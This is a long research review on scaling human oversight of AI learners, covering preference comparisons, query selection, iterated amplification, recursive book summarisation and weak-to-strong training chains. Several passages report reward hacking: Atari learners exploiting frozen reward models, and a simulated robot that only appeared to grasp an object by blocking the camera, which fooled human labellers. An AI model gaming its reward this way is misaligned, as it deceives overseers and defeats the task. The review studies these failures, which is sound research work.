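Christiano and colleagues described the rule as "a crude approximation" to the uncertainty of the reward model. Three networks give only a rough idea of how much uncertainty the labels leave. Variance is also a rougher measure than BALD, the information measure from the first section. Network predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as predictions of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, but a label provides about twice as many bits on average in the second case. Neither measure accounts for whether the answer could change what the learner does, the problem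 that Krueger and colleagues illustrated with a corridor. Christiano and colleagues cited that work and said that the algorithm would ideally choose questions by the expected value of their answers.

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine Atari games but dropped selection by disagreement, because it did no better than random selection and slowed down the updates of the reward model. They instead had the learner first imitate recordings of a person playing, which typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. The recordings helped most in games where a learner that starts by playing randomly hardly ever reaches anything worth comparing.

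Christiano and colleagues found that the learner would have needed many more comparisons to do equally well if people had compared single frames of the robots instead of clips. Longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison but less per frame, and people took longer to watch them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest clips that avoided this. Training the reward model on exact scores instead of comparisons worked much worse for the robots, where the scale of the rewards varies a lot. In the games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

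### When the labels stop

In another test, the learner received nearly as many labels, but all from the beginning of training. The results were poor, and some were bizarre. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

The reward model had been trained only on clips of a beginner. A player that moves at random constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the model probably learned that missing is bad but very little about scoring. Its predictions may have been accurate for the beginner, but as the learner improved, it reached situations that the labels did not cover and maximised a reward that captured only part of the goal.

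Ibarz and colleagues showed that even a reward model from a successful run can fail in this way. They stopped updating such models and used them to train new learners from scratch. The new learners did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though the reward models were already good at the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, and the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

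Continued labelling tends to correct such an exploit. Once the learner relies on the exploit, it appears in the clips, people reject those clips, and the reward model learns to give it less reward. This works even if the algorithm picks clips at random. If a fifth of the learner's clips show the exploit, 36% of random pairs include at least one such clip. Selection by disagreement could miss the exploit if all three networks share the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily while it continued.

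In a chain, each overseer would therefore have to keep judging its successor throughout training, rather than label a batch of early behaviour and leave the rest to a fixed reward model.

More labels do not help if the exploit also fools the person giving them. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People rewarded this behaviour, and more such labels would have reinforced it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the image to make depth easier to judge, which improved people's judgement rather than the choice of questions.

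### Query selection since 2017

Choosing clips carefully helps little at the start of training, when the learner moves at random and its clips contain little to compare. *PEBBLE* (2021) therefore has the learner first explore without any reward, seeking out situations it has not yet visited, so that even the first questions concern varied behaviour. It also recalculates the rewards for all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that the learner can reuse that experience.

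In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used this method to compare ways of choosing questions. They simulated several imperfect teachers, including one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that paid more attention to the end of a clip. For a four-legged walking robot, selecting pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, or on which a single model was unsure, worked better than random selection. Selecting pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible worked no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

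The uncertain pairs were more often ties, yet the learner still did better with them. A teacher who can declare a tie tells the reward model that the two clips deserve the same reward, so this result is consistent with the first section's warning about coin flips. Lee and colleagues also found that the effects of such design choices varied between tasks, and that wrong labels often hurt performance badly.

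Later papers have cited these results more confidently than the results justify. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement because it "reliably" produced the best learners in the 2021 comparison. *RENEW* (2026) cites the 2017 experiment for the "well-established finding" that selecting questions saves labels, although selection made some learners in that experiment worse. In *RENEW*'s own test, which used comparisons to learn how an environment works, asking where an ensemble disagreed roughly halved the final error on a small sliding-tile puzzle.

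Other recent results range from a small gain to a very large one. In *LEMUR* (2026), selecting the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates was only modestly better than random selection, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. In *SPEAR* (2026), a robot that learned to open a drawer succeeded 14% of the time with random questions and 70% with questions about pairs that were easy to tell apart. The overseer, a simulation of models that judge images, could decline to answer, so random selection wasted many questions. Choosing questions that were both easy to answer and informative worked best. An overseer in a chain might also have to decline some questions, but avoiding them would leave the hardest cases without labels.

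Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the 2017 test in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, using 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, most from simulated robots. They gave each reward model only 60 simulated labels, of which 5% to 10% were wrong. They tested three rules for selecting questions, each with five methods of estimating the model's uncertainty, and compared them with random selection. Only the rule based on the same information measure as BALD did at least as well as random selection with all five methods.

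Even with this rule, the benefit depended on the method. Zhou and Biyik scored each reward model on how quickly it learned to predict the answers. Selecting questions raised the score of an ensemble of five networks by 0.12 and those of two other methods by 0.03 and 0.04. They found no statistically significant gain for the remaining two, including their own new method, which updates a small set of numbers after each answer instead of retraining several networks. With selected questions, the new method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. With random questions, it scored only 0.01 lower than it did with selected ones, which was still about 0.04 above the ensemble with selected questions. Improving how the model learned from each answer therefore helped more than selecting the questions.

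The differences between reward models also mattered less once learners trained on them. With selected questions, all five methods produced learners with similar final performance, either equal to or slightly below that of learners trained on the true reward. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated labels with answers from many real people, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, because people's preferences differed.

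## Algorithmic puzzles and book summaries, 2018 to 2021: learning from answers built with the learner's help

The people who compared Atari clips could judge them unaided. Two later experiments at OpenAI tested the other half of Christiano's idea, in which an overseer uses the learner's answers to handle tasks too large for it to handle alone. The 2018 experiment used small puzzles, with a short program in place of the human overseer. In the 2021 experiment, people judged summaries of books they had not read.

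### Thirteen steps in two questions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, studied questions that an overseer can split into parts but cannot answer directly. The learner answers the parts, and the overseer combines them into a full answer. The learner then trains to give that full answer in a single step, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. Like ALBA, the method uses amplification followed by distillation, but it keeps improving one learner instead of training a series of separate ones, and that learner imitates the combined answers instead of maximising rewards.

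One of the five tasks uses permutations. A permutation leads from every item in a set to a next item, and never from two items to the same one. Suppose it leads from 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 2, from 2 to 7 and from 7 back to 1. The question is which item lies 13 steps from item 1. Let P(k, x) be the item k steps from x. The program that acts as the overseer can look up single steps, and it splits longer journeys in half:

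P(2k, x) = P(k, P(k, x))

P(2k + 1, x) = P(1, P(k, P(k, x)))

For 13 steps, k is 6. The program asks the learner which item lies six steps from 1, and the learner answers 3. It then asks which item lies six steps from 3, and the learner answers 5. The program looks up the last step, from 5 to 2, and the learner then trains on 2 as the answer to the 13-step question.

The learner could answer the six-step questions because it had already trained on answers built from three-step questions, which the program can answer with lookups alone. The puzzles grew to 64 items and 63 steps, which takes five levels of halving. For the longest question, the program asks the learner two questions and does one lookup, instead of the 63 lookups it would need without the learner.

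Some other tasks don't break down so neatly. To find the first stop on the shortest route between two points in a network, the program asks the learner for that stop directly. It then gets a second candidate, which is either another suggestion from the learner or a random neighbouring point. It discards suggestions that are not neighbours of the starting point, and if two candidates remain, it keeps the one that the learner estimates is closer to the destination. The result only has to be slightly better than the learner's first guess for the learner to improve by imitating it. When replies contradict one another, the program can return a question mark instead of an answer.

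Training never uses an answer key, so what counts as the right answer depends entirely on how the overseer splits questions and combines replies.

### A model of the overseer

Learning these tasks takes tens of millions of answers, more than a person could help to build. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the overseer. The overseer answers randomly drawn questions with the learner's help, and the system records each subquestion the overseer asks, each reply and the final answer. The second network learns from these records to predict the overseer's decisions. It then takes the overseer's place and builds answers to many more questions, and the learner trains on those answers.

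The model of the overseer needs far fewer examples than the learner because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies. However, its training has to continue throughout, because the learner's first replies are random and so early records contain few sensible replies to combine.

| Task | Calls to the overseer program |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
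| Follow a permutation for up to 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group of connected points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of learner on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The overseer supplied at least 400 times fewer examples, even on the last task. The learner trained with amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than the one trained on correct answers.

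Amplification required about twice as much computation per question. Building one answer meant running the learner and the model of the overseer between three and ten times each. The learner then trained on that answer about ten times, so building it took about as much computation as learning from it. Training took no longer, because a separate machine built the answers in parallel.

The accuracy figures for permutations show errors passing from level to level. The learner was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate than the learner was on questions one level easier. A wrong reply to either of the two easier questions nearly always makes the full answer wrong, because a permutation never maps two items to the same item. If imitation added errors on 0.1% of questions at every level, the error rate could be at most 0.1% at the first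 level, 0.3% at the second and 3.1% at the fifth.

This growth is much slower than in the earlier example with 20 consultations per verdict. The learner can also recover from early mistakes, because the system discards each answer after about ten uses and keeps building new ones with the improved learner. In ALBA, somebody would have to retrain the earlier learners. Using an average of the learner's recent versions to answer the parts also seemed to make training more stable.

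### Puzzles that were known to divide

The 2018 experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable and efficient when an overseer knows how to split the questions. It did not test whether people can split difficult real tasks, because a program split the questions and the researchers chose tasks for which they could write such a program. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using a real person would have introduced complications, and that the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to surpass it.

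Christiano and colleagues expected people to manage realistic tasks too. A person comparing two designs for a transit system could ask copies of the learner about costs, usefulness and risks, then weigh the replies. The copies don't have to cooperate efficiently, because the learner can still learn from a combined answer that is only 10% better than its own. But weighing cost against usefulness requires value judgements, unlike following a permutation. Yudkowsky's doubts about dividing intellectual work concern tasks that require such judgements, so the puzzle results don't resolve them.

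The experiment also left out active learning. The researchers drew questions for the overseer at random from a distribution they had designed to include all the parts the program might query. Designing such a distribution would be a problem for a realistic task. Using an algorithm to choose questions on which the overseer model's predictions were uncertain might have reduced the number of calls further.

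Faithfulness is easy to measure here because the correct answers used for testing are also the answers the program would reach if it worked through every part itself. The learner's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with its overseer under those conditions. It doesn't show how the learner gets its answers, because the learner can solve the problem in a completely different way from the program.

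### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) returned to human judgement and reinforcement learning in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens.

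The model first summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book. Further rounds combine up to eight summaries at a time until one remains, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries. The same model works at every level and also sees its summaries of earlier parts so that it can follow the story.

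Labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. For summaries of a passage, they read the original text. For higher-level summaries, they read only the model's summaries of the parts, so the model helped them judge its own later work.

This help saved a lot of time. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books. However, a label for one passage contains much less information about what makes a good book summary than a summary of the whole book does. Wu and colleagues did not train a model directly on whole books, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many fewer hours the method needs to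 reach the same quality.

They measured whether demonstrations (summaries written by people) or comparisons were more useful for passages. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and a comparison took about 1.8 minutes when people made three for the same passage. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. When both models had twice as many labels, the one trained on both kinds was significantly better, although its comparisons had taken less than a third as long as the demonstrations they replaced.

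The researchers chose tasks to label partly by hand and partly at random, without using an algorithm to find informative ones. They started with the first passages of each book, added the first summary of summaries once the results looked reasonable, and finally drew a random level and a random task within it. The choice still mattered, because labels for the highest levels added little or nothing. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level.

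### The verdict of people who had read the book

For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. They wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. A 6 is similar to the average human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

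These ratings come close to a test of faithfulness in which the standard is the opinion of someone who has read the whole book. During training, labellers judged a summary only against the text it summarised, even if that text was a faulty summary. The whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level had scored against their own inputs. A model can therefore satisfy its overseers at every step and still produce a summary that an informed reader rates much lower. The ratings do not show how often a labeller who saw only the summaries would have disagreed with someone who knew the book about which summary was better.

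A passage from *Pride and Prejudice* illustrates how a mistake can carry over to later levels. Someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level would see the proposal in the text to be summarised and have no reason to mark it as wrong. Later levels also can't restore details that an earlier summary left out, such as a clue in a mystery novel that may have looked too minor to include.

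The researchers checked informally how much information reaches the final summaries. These contained correct answers to only 10 of 100 questions about books and films, and partial or indirect answers to another 12. When the researchers included the question in the instructions at every level, the results contained correct answers to 29 and partial answers to 8. Part of the loss therefore comes from splitting the text without knowing what will matter later.

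Errors at lower levels also made the human labels less reliable. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why training on all levels brought no improvement. Their last large model, which had the most training data from all levels, was worse than its predecessor at every level. They had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug in the code, so the decline is weak evidence that errors grow with each level. The lower scores for whole books are better evidence, although readers of the whole book also applied a stricter standard.

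The researchers considered letting labellers consult the original text whenever the summaries were confusing. This might have stopped some errors from spreading, but it was impractical at the time because the models could take only short inputs and labellers would have had more work. A person can still use the saved summaries to trace a suspicious claim from the final summary down to the original passage. This resembles the top-down search Christiano had proposed for finding rare failures.

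The experiment also omitted the last distillation step, which would have trained a single model to summarize a book directly. Each new book therefore still required more than 200 separate summaries.

### Splitting and retraining since 2025

Several recent systems split problems into parts and retrain on the results, but most of them can check their answers automatically. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a language model divides a theorem into smaller steps, which the system solves separately and combines into a complete formal proof for further training. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier variants of a problem, then easier variants of those, and learns from verified solutions. Further training on such variants during a test raised the model's score on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, from 73% to 90%.

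Other methods learn how to split a problem by checking the final result against a known answer. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) rewards a model when its combined solution is correct, and argues that this also favours attempts with more correct parts. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for writing sub-questions that help another model reach the correct answer. Both use known answers to judge ways of splitting, whereas in the 2018 experiment the overseer's way of splitting determined what counted as correct. These methods therefore cannot be used unchanged where only human judgement can determine whether an answer is correct.

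*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a method much like the learned overseer. Its models split long inputs as they work and pass the pieces to further language model calls. The researchers assumed that answering these calls needs no special training, and that the main difficulty is learning when and how to make them. They collected 2,250 attempts by a large model on 750 tasks, filtered them, and trained a much smaller model on the attempts they kept. The small model became better and more efficient at such tasks. As in 2018, a modest number of demonstrations taught the model how to coordinate, but these came from another model, and the small model was trained in one round, not a chain.

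Systems without an answer key have to rely on the combined answer. In *J-Zero* (2026), a model splits a task into three to five parts and combines the solutions into one answer for training. When combining them, it is instructed to resolve contradictions and correct obvious errors. The company Deep Cogito says on the page for *Cogito v1 preview* that it trains its models by iterated distillation and amplification. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big, releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* describes this as training a model on its own chains of reasoning. That matches the idea of learning from slower thought, but in this description no person coordinates the work. The reported gains come from the company's internal tests.

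*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) returns to controlled experiments, using three algorithmic tasks in which a model builds answers from its own solutions to smaller problems. Retraining on these answers gradually extended the range of problems the model could solve reliably, but models that started out weaker gained less. Progress broke down when the rules for combining solutions were faulty, which can happen even if the solutions to the smaller problems are all correct. Filtering out bad answers restored progress, but it could leave important kinds of problems with no training answers. A few human labels would probably be most useful for those problems, and a simple way to find them would be to record which problems the filter leaves unanswered.

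## Chains of language models, 2023 to 2026

In the puzzle and book experiments, the overseer could handle harder questions than the learner because it worked through them in parts. A chain can also have a weaker model teach a stronger one directly, without this advantage. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with the GPT-4 family, then the company's strongest models, by training large models on labels from much smaller ones. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system.

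This reverses the relationship between overseer and learner in ALBA, where the overseer gets more time so that it can judge better than the learner. Here the teacher answers in a single step and should be worse than its student. The student also learns by imitating labels, whereas an ALBA learner maximises rewards. Any improvement over the teacher has to come from what the student already learned from large amounts of text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already contains some information about whether the code does what the user asked, and the labels may only need to train it to report that information.

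### How far a student surpasses its teacher

Each test involves three training runs. The researchers first train a small model on correct labels, and it then labels a new set of examples. Next, a large model trains on the small model's labels. Finally, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. Burns and colleagues measure the share of the gap that the student closes:

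performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In a small experiment with image classifiers, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the ceiling was 74.9%. A student trained on the teacher's labels reached 64.2%, recovering 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of the gap.

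The main experiments covered three kinds of task. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered in one step | As the student gets larger | With intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | From almost 0 to over 40% | Recovery falls | Clear improvement |
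| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, hardly ever over 20% | Recovery stays low | No improvement |

The last task matters most for Christiano's proposal, because its correct labels are people's own choices and the student is a reward model. If the teacher predicts 60% of people's choices and the ceiling is 75%, recovering 10% of the gap brings the student to only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to reproduce the answers, without telling it which ones people preferred. They did not train a learner on these reward models, so the experiment does not show whether a learner would exploit the remaining errors, as happened in the Atari games.

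### Why intermediate models helped mainly in chess

To test bootstrapping, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student. Only the first teacher trained on correct chess moves. Each later model trained on its predecessor's labels for 50,000 new chess puzzles. Similarly, people directly oversee only the first learner in ALBA.

Intermediate models help when students recover a much larger share of small gaps than of large ones. Suppose the first teacher solves 20% of the puzzles, and correct labels would bring the next three models to 35%, 50% and 65%. If the first teacher trains the largest model directly and that model recovers 5% of the gap between 20% and 65%, it reaches 22%. If each of three smaller steps recovers 40% of its gap, the models reach 26%, 36% and 47%. Similarly, in the real experiment, accuracy levelled off in direct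 training as the gap between teacher and student grew, but continued to rise in the chain.

In the other two tasks, recovery did not fall as the gap grew, and Burns and colleagues think this is why intermediate models added little. But even at constant recovery, a chain should help slightly, because each new teacher is slightly better than the last. In the example with people's preferences, if correct labels would bring the intermediate models to 65% and 70%, three steps that each recover 10% would take the final student to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% with one step. A gain that small would be easy to miss in experiments the paper calls preliminary. A model trained on imperfect labels may also be a worse teacher than an equally accurate one trained on correct labels, since its mistakes may be easier for the next model to copy.

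When OpenAI announced the results, it described "signs of life" from bootstrapping. The evidence comes mainly from chess, where the best move does not depend on anyone's preferences. Even in chess, some students trained by very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

### Mistakes a student cannot copy

A student with unlimited examples and training time would learn to reproduce its teacher's labels exactly. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy at predicting people's preferences rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

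Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues then made copying easy by giving the teacher only some of the features available to the student. The student could reproduce every label and hardly improved on its teacher. This casts doubt on how well a small model can stand in for a person, because language models learn from human text and human mistakes may be much easier for them to copy than those of another model. The researchers acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic for this reason.

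Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved for small neural networks that a student can correct its teacher. They illustrate the idea with pictures of dogs, in which the face is easy to recognise and the tail is hard. A teacher that recognises only faces has to guess when a picture shows just a tail, but it correctly labels pictures that show both. A more flexible student can learn from those pictures that tails also indicate dogs, and can then classify the pictures that show just a tail.

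With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's mistakes early in training. If training continues until the student reproduces every one of the teacher's labels, its error rate rises again to nearly that of the teacher. The proof also assumes that the teacher's mistakes are effectively random. A teacher that consistently labelled lone tails as cats would give its student evidence for a false rule.

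*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* links the improvement to how much the two models disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that always agrees with its teacher is not guaranteed to improve on it. The bound depends on its assumptions, because a student can also be wrong when it disagrees with its teacher.

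Under other assumptions, some error always remains. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) considers a strong model that can answer in several ways but does not reliably answer in the way people want. The weak teacher is better at answering in that way, but its answers are biased. For example, people may want brief answers. The small model's answers are brief but often wrong, while the large model's are accurate but sometimes long. Training the large model on the small model's answers makes it briefer but also passes on the bias.

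One alternative is to show the large model a few of the small model's answers and let it write its own labels. It has to infer from the examples that people want brevity. If it infers this correctly 90% of the time, 10% of its new labels will be long answers, however many it writes. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their framework, both methods leave an error that more data cannot remove. They also constructed an idealised method without this error, but it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

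The two proofs reach different conclusions because they assume different kinds of mistakes. As in training on rewards, random mistakes average out but consistent ones do not. The shared errors between models described earlier suggest that consistent mistakes are common.

### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Burns and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own opinion. For a question with two possible answers, the student trains towards a mixture:

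target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's verdict

The student's verdict is 0 or 1, and its weight in the training target, α, rises to at most 0.75 during training. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student labels it true. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student becomes more confident that the statement is true even though the teacher rated it probably false.

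This method raised the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest student. But OpenAI acknowledged that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data. A strong model's confidence may be good evidence about a scientific fact, but it is weaker evidence about which of two answers people prefer. The method also reduces the influence of the labels, which are the student's only connection to human judgement.

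### A network that estimates which labels are right

Another remedy is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's accuracy was about 60%, but not when it was 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the teacher's internal state instead of its stated confidence to estimate whether its answers are correct. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers. A trust function is a small neural network that takes the last layer's numbers at the end of the teacher's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers train it on the teacher's answers to questions with known answers, each marked right or wrong. The trust function then scores the teacher's answers to new questions,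 and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

A teacher model with 0.6 billion parameters labelled chess puzzles for a student model with 14 billion. The student solved 38.1% of the test puzzles after training on unfiltered labels, 37.5% after training on labels selected by the teacher's confidence, and 44.1% after training on labels selected by the trust function.

The advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions. A 14-billion-parameter student averaged 86.0% on five tests with unfiltered labels, 87.1% with filtered labels and 87.0% with correct labels. The trust function that filtered the labels had trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from a different test. A filter that needed far less data, the teacher's confidence when given five example questions, produced an average of 86.5%. With another family of models, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 77.9% with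 the confidence filter and 80.9% with the trust function.

In mathematics, the students learned by reinforcement learning, as they would in ALBA, with the teacher's answers as labels in place of the correct ones. In one test, a student solved 45.8% of the problems before training and only 43.0% after training on unfiltered labels. It solved 51.1% after training on filtered labels and 51.7% after training on correct labels.

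### Two measures of recovery

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement each student achieved, but they start from a different baseline than Burns and colleagues:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

The choice of measure makes a large difference on the multiple-choice questions, where the teacher scored 52.6% and the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.4%. With unfiltered labels, the student recovers 87% of the possible improvement by the newer measure and 97% by the older one, which would give the model 78% before any training.

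In chess, the new measure gives higher figures than the older one. The untrained models score zero because they often fail to state a valid move in the required form, so learning the form alone counts as recovery. One student trained on filtered labels solved 41.5% of the puzzles, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct labels. Its recovery is 76% by the new measure and 50% by the older one, which subtracts the teacher's 28.5% from both figures. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result "near-lossless" only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the student's accuracy and that of one trained on correct labels. This student did not meet that standard, and those that did recovered more than 90% by either measure.

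### The chess chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the teacher of a larger one, from 0.6 billion parameters up to 14 billion. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the weakest teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
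| One step from the weakest teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| One step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Same number of correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Without the filter, the chain improved the final student by only one point over a single step from the weakest teacher. With the filter, the improvement was 4.1 points, and the chain's lead grew from one generation to the next. A single step with a larger teacher achieved about half of that gain, reaching 46.1%, and the earlier links in the chain account for the other 2.1 points.

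A difference of two points may not mean much, because scores seem to vary by about that much for reasons unrelated to label quality. In a separate test, the student with four billion parameters scored 38.7% with 25,000 correct labels but 36.3% with 50,000. The paper's significance tests account for chance in which puzzles were selected for the test, but not for differences between training runs. The final student's lead of about eight points over a student trained on correct labels is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

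### How filtered labels can beat correct ones

The student trained on the teacher's imperfect moves outperformed the one trained on correct moves mainly because they trained on different puzzles. The correctly labelled puzzles were selected at random, whereas the other student's puzzles were selected using the trust function.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated the effect of selecting puzzles from the effect of using the teacher's moves, for a single step from the weakest teacher. They kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones from the dataset. The 14-billion-parameter student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves and 39.9% with correct moves for random puzzles. Selecting the puzzles therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 4.2 points gained over random puzzles, and the same selection could help anyone who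 already had correct labels.

The other half point comes from moves that the dataset wrongly marks as mistakes. The teacher and the dataset disagreed on 4.73% of the selected puzzles, but Stockfish, a very strong chess program, often rated the teacher's move higher. Many positions probably have several winning moves, but the dataset lists only one.

It is less clear why the selected puzzles are so useful. They are easier on average, so the researchers also trained students on unfiltered labels for random puzzles of the same difficulty. This raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 27.0% to 29.7% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. Easier puzzles therefore explain part of the benefit for small students but none of it for large ones. The selected examples also tend to change a student in similar directions, which may make learning more stable, but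 this does not explain why the selection produces stronger chess players.

A preference for easy examples could become a problem in a long chain. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct moves for easy puzzles only, the models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as untrained models or slightly worse.

### Correct labels at every link

Each trust function reads the internal state of one particular teacher, so each new teacher needs a new trust function and more puzzles with known answers. This chain therefore probably uses ground truth at every link, whereas the chess chain of Burns and colleagues used it only at the start. That could explain why filtered students kept improving along the chain instead of accumulating their teachers' mistakes.

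Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not state how many correct labels each generation required. In separate tests, they trained trust functions for the weakest chess teacher on different numbers of labelled puzzles. They measured how often the trust function gives a randomly chosen correct label a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Labelled puzzles | Correct label scored higher |
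|---|---|
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 50,000 | 96% |

A chain of four teachers would need 200,000 correct labels if each trust function used 50,000 labelled puzzles, four times as many as were used to train the student directly on correct moves. With 1,000 per teacher, the total would be 4,000, but the filter would let more mistakes through. The researchers also trained their weak teachers on 10,000 correct puzzles to make them state valid moves. The chain's high score is therefore not evidence that it needed fewer correct labels.

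Deciding how many labels to keep can take further correct labels. For one test, the researchers used 3,000 labelled puzzles to find a cut-off that would keep the error rate among the selected labels below 10%. They calculated an upper limit on that rate:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled puzzles above the cut-off, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With n = 474 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 4.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate can be at most 5.1%. The chosen cut-off kept about 16% of the teacher's labels, and their actual error rate stayed below 10%.

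This limit is strictly valid only for a cut-off chosen in advance, but the researchers had compared 3,000 cut-offs. Correcting for this raises the second term to about 10.4 points, more than the whole allowance, and no cut-off passed the stricter test. Several thousand correct labels were therefore not enough to guarantee even a 10% error rate by this method. A long chain would need a much lower target because errors can multiply.

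### Where the trust function fails

A trust function trained on one multiple-choice test usually works on another. With the weakest teacher, it scored correct labels above wrong ones 92% of the time on average. A trust function trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, slightly better than guessing. An overseer that judges many kinds of behaviour would therefore probably need correct labels for each kind.

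Results also varied between tests with the same format. The figure was above 99% for school science questions but only 76% for questions about social situations. With a teacher from another family, it was 69%, and about a quarter of the selected labels were wrong. The questions about social situations come closest to the judgements people would have to supply in Christiano's scheme, although they still have an answer key. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test trust functions on people's preferences, the task where Burns and colleagues had the least success.

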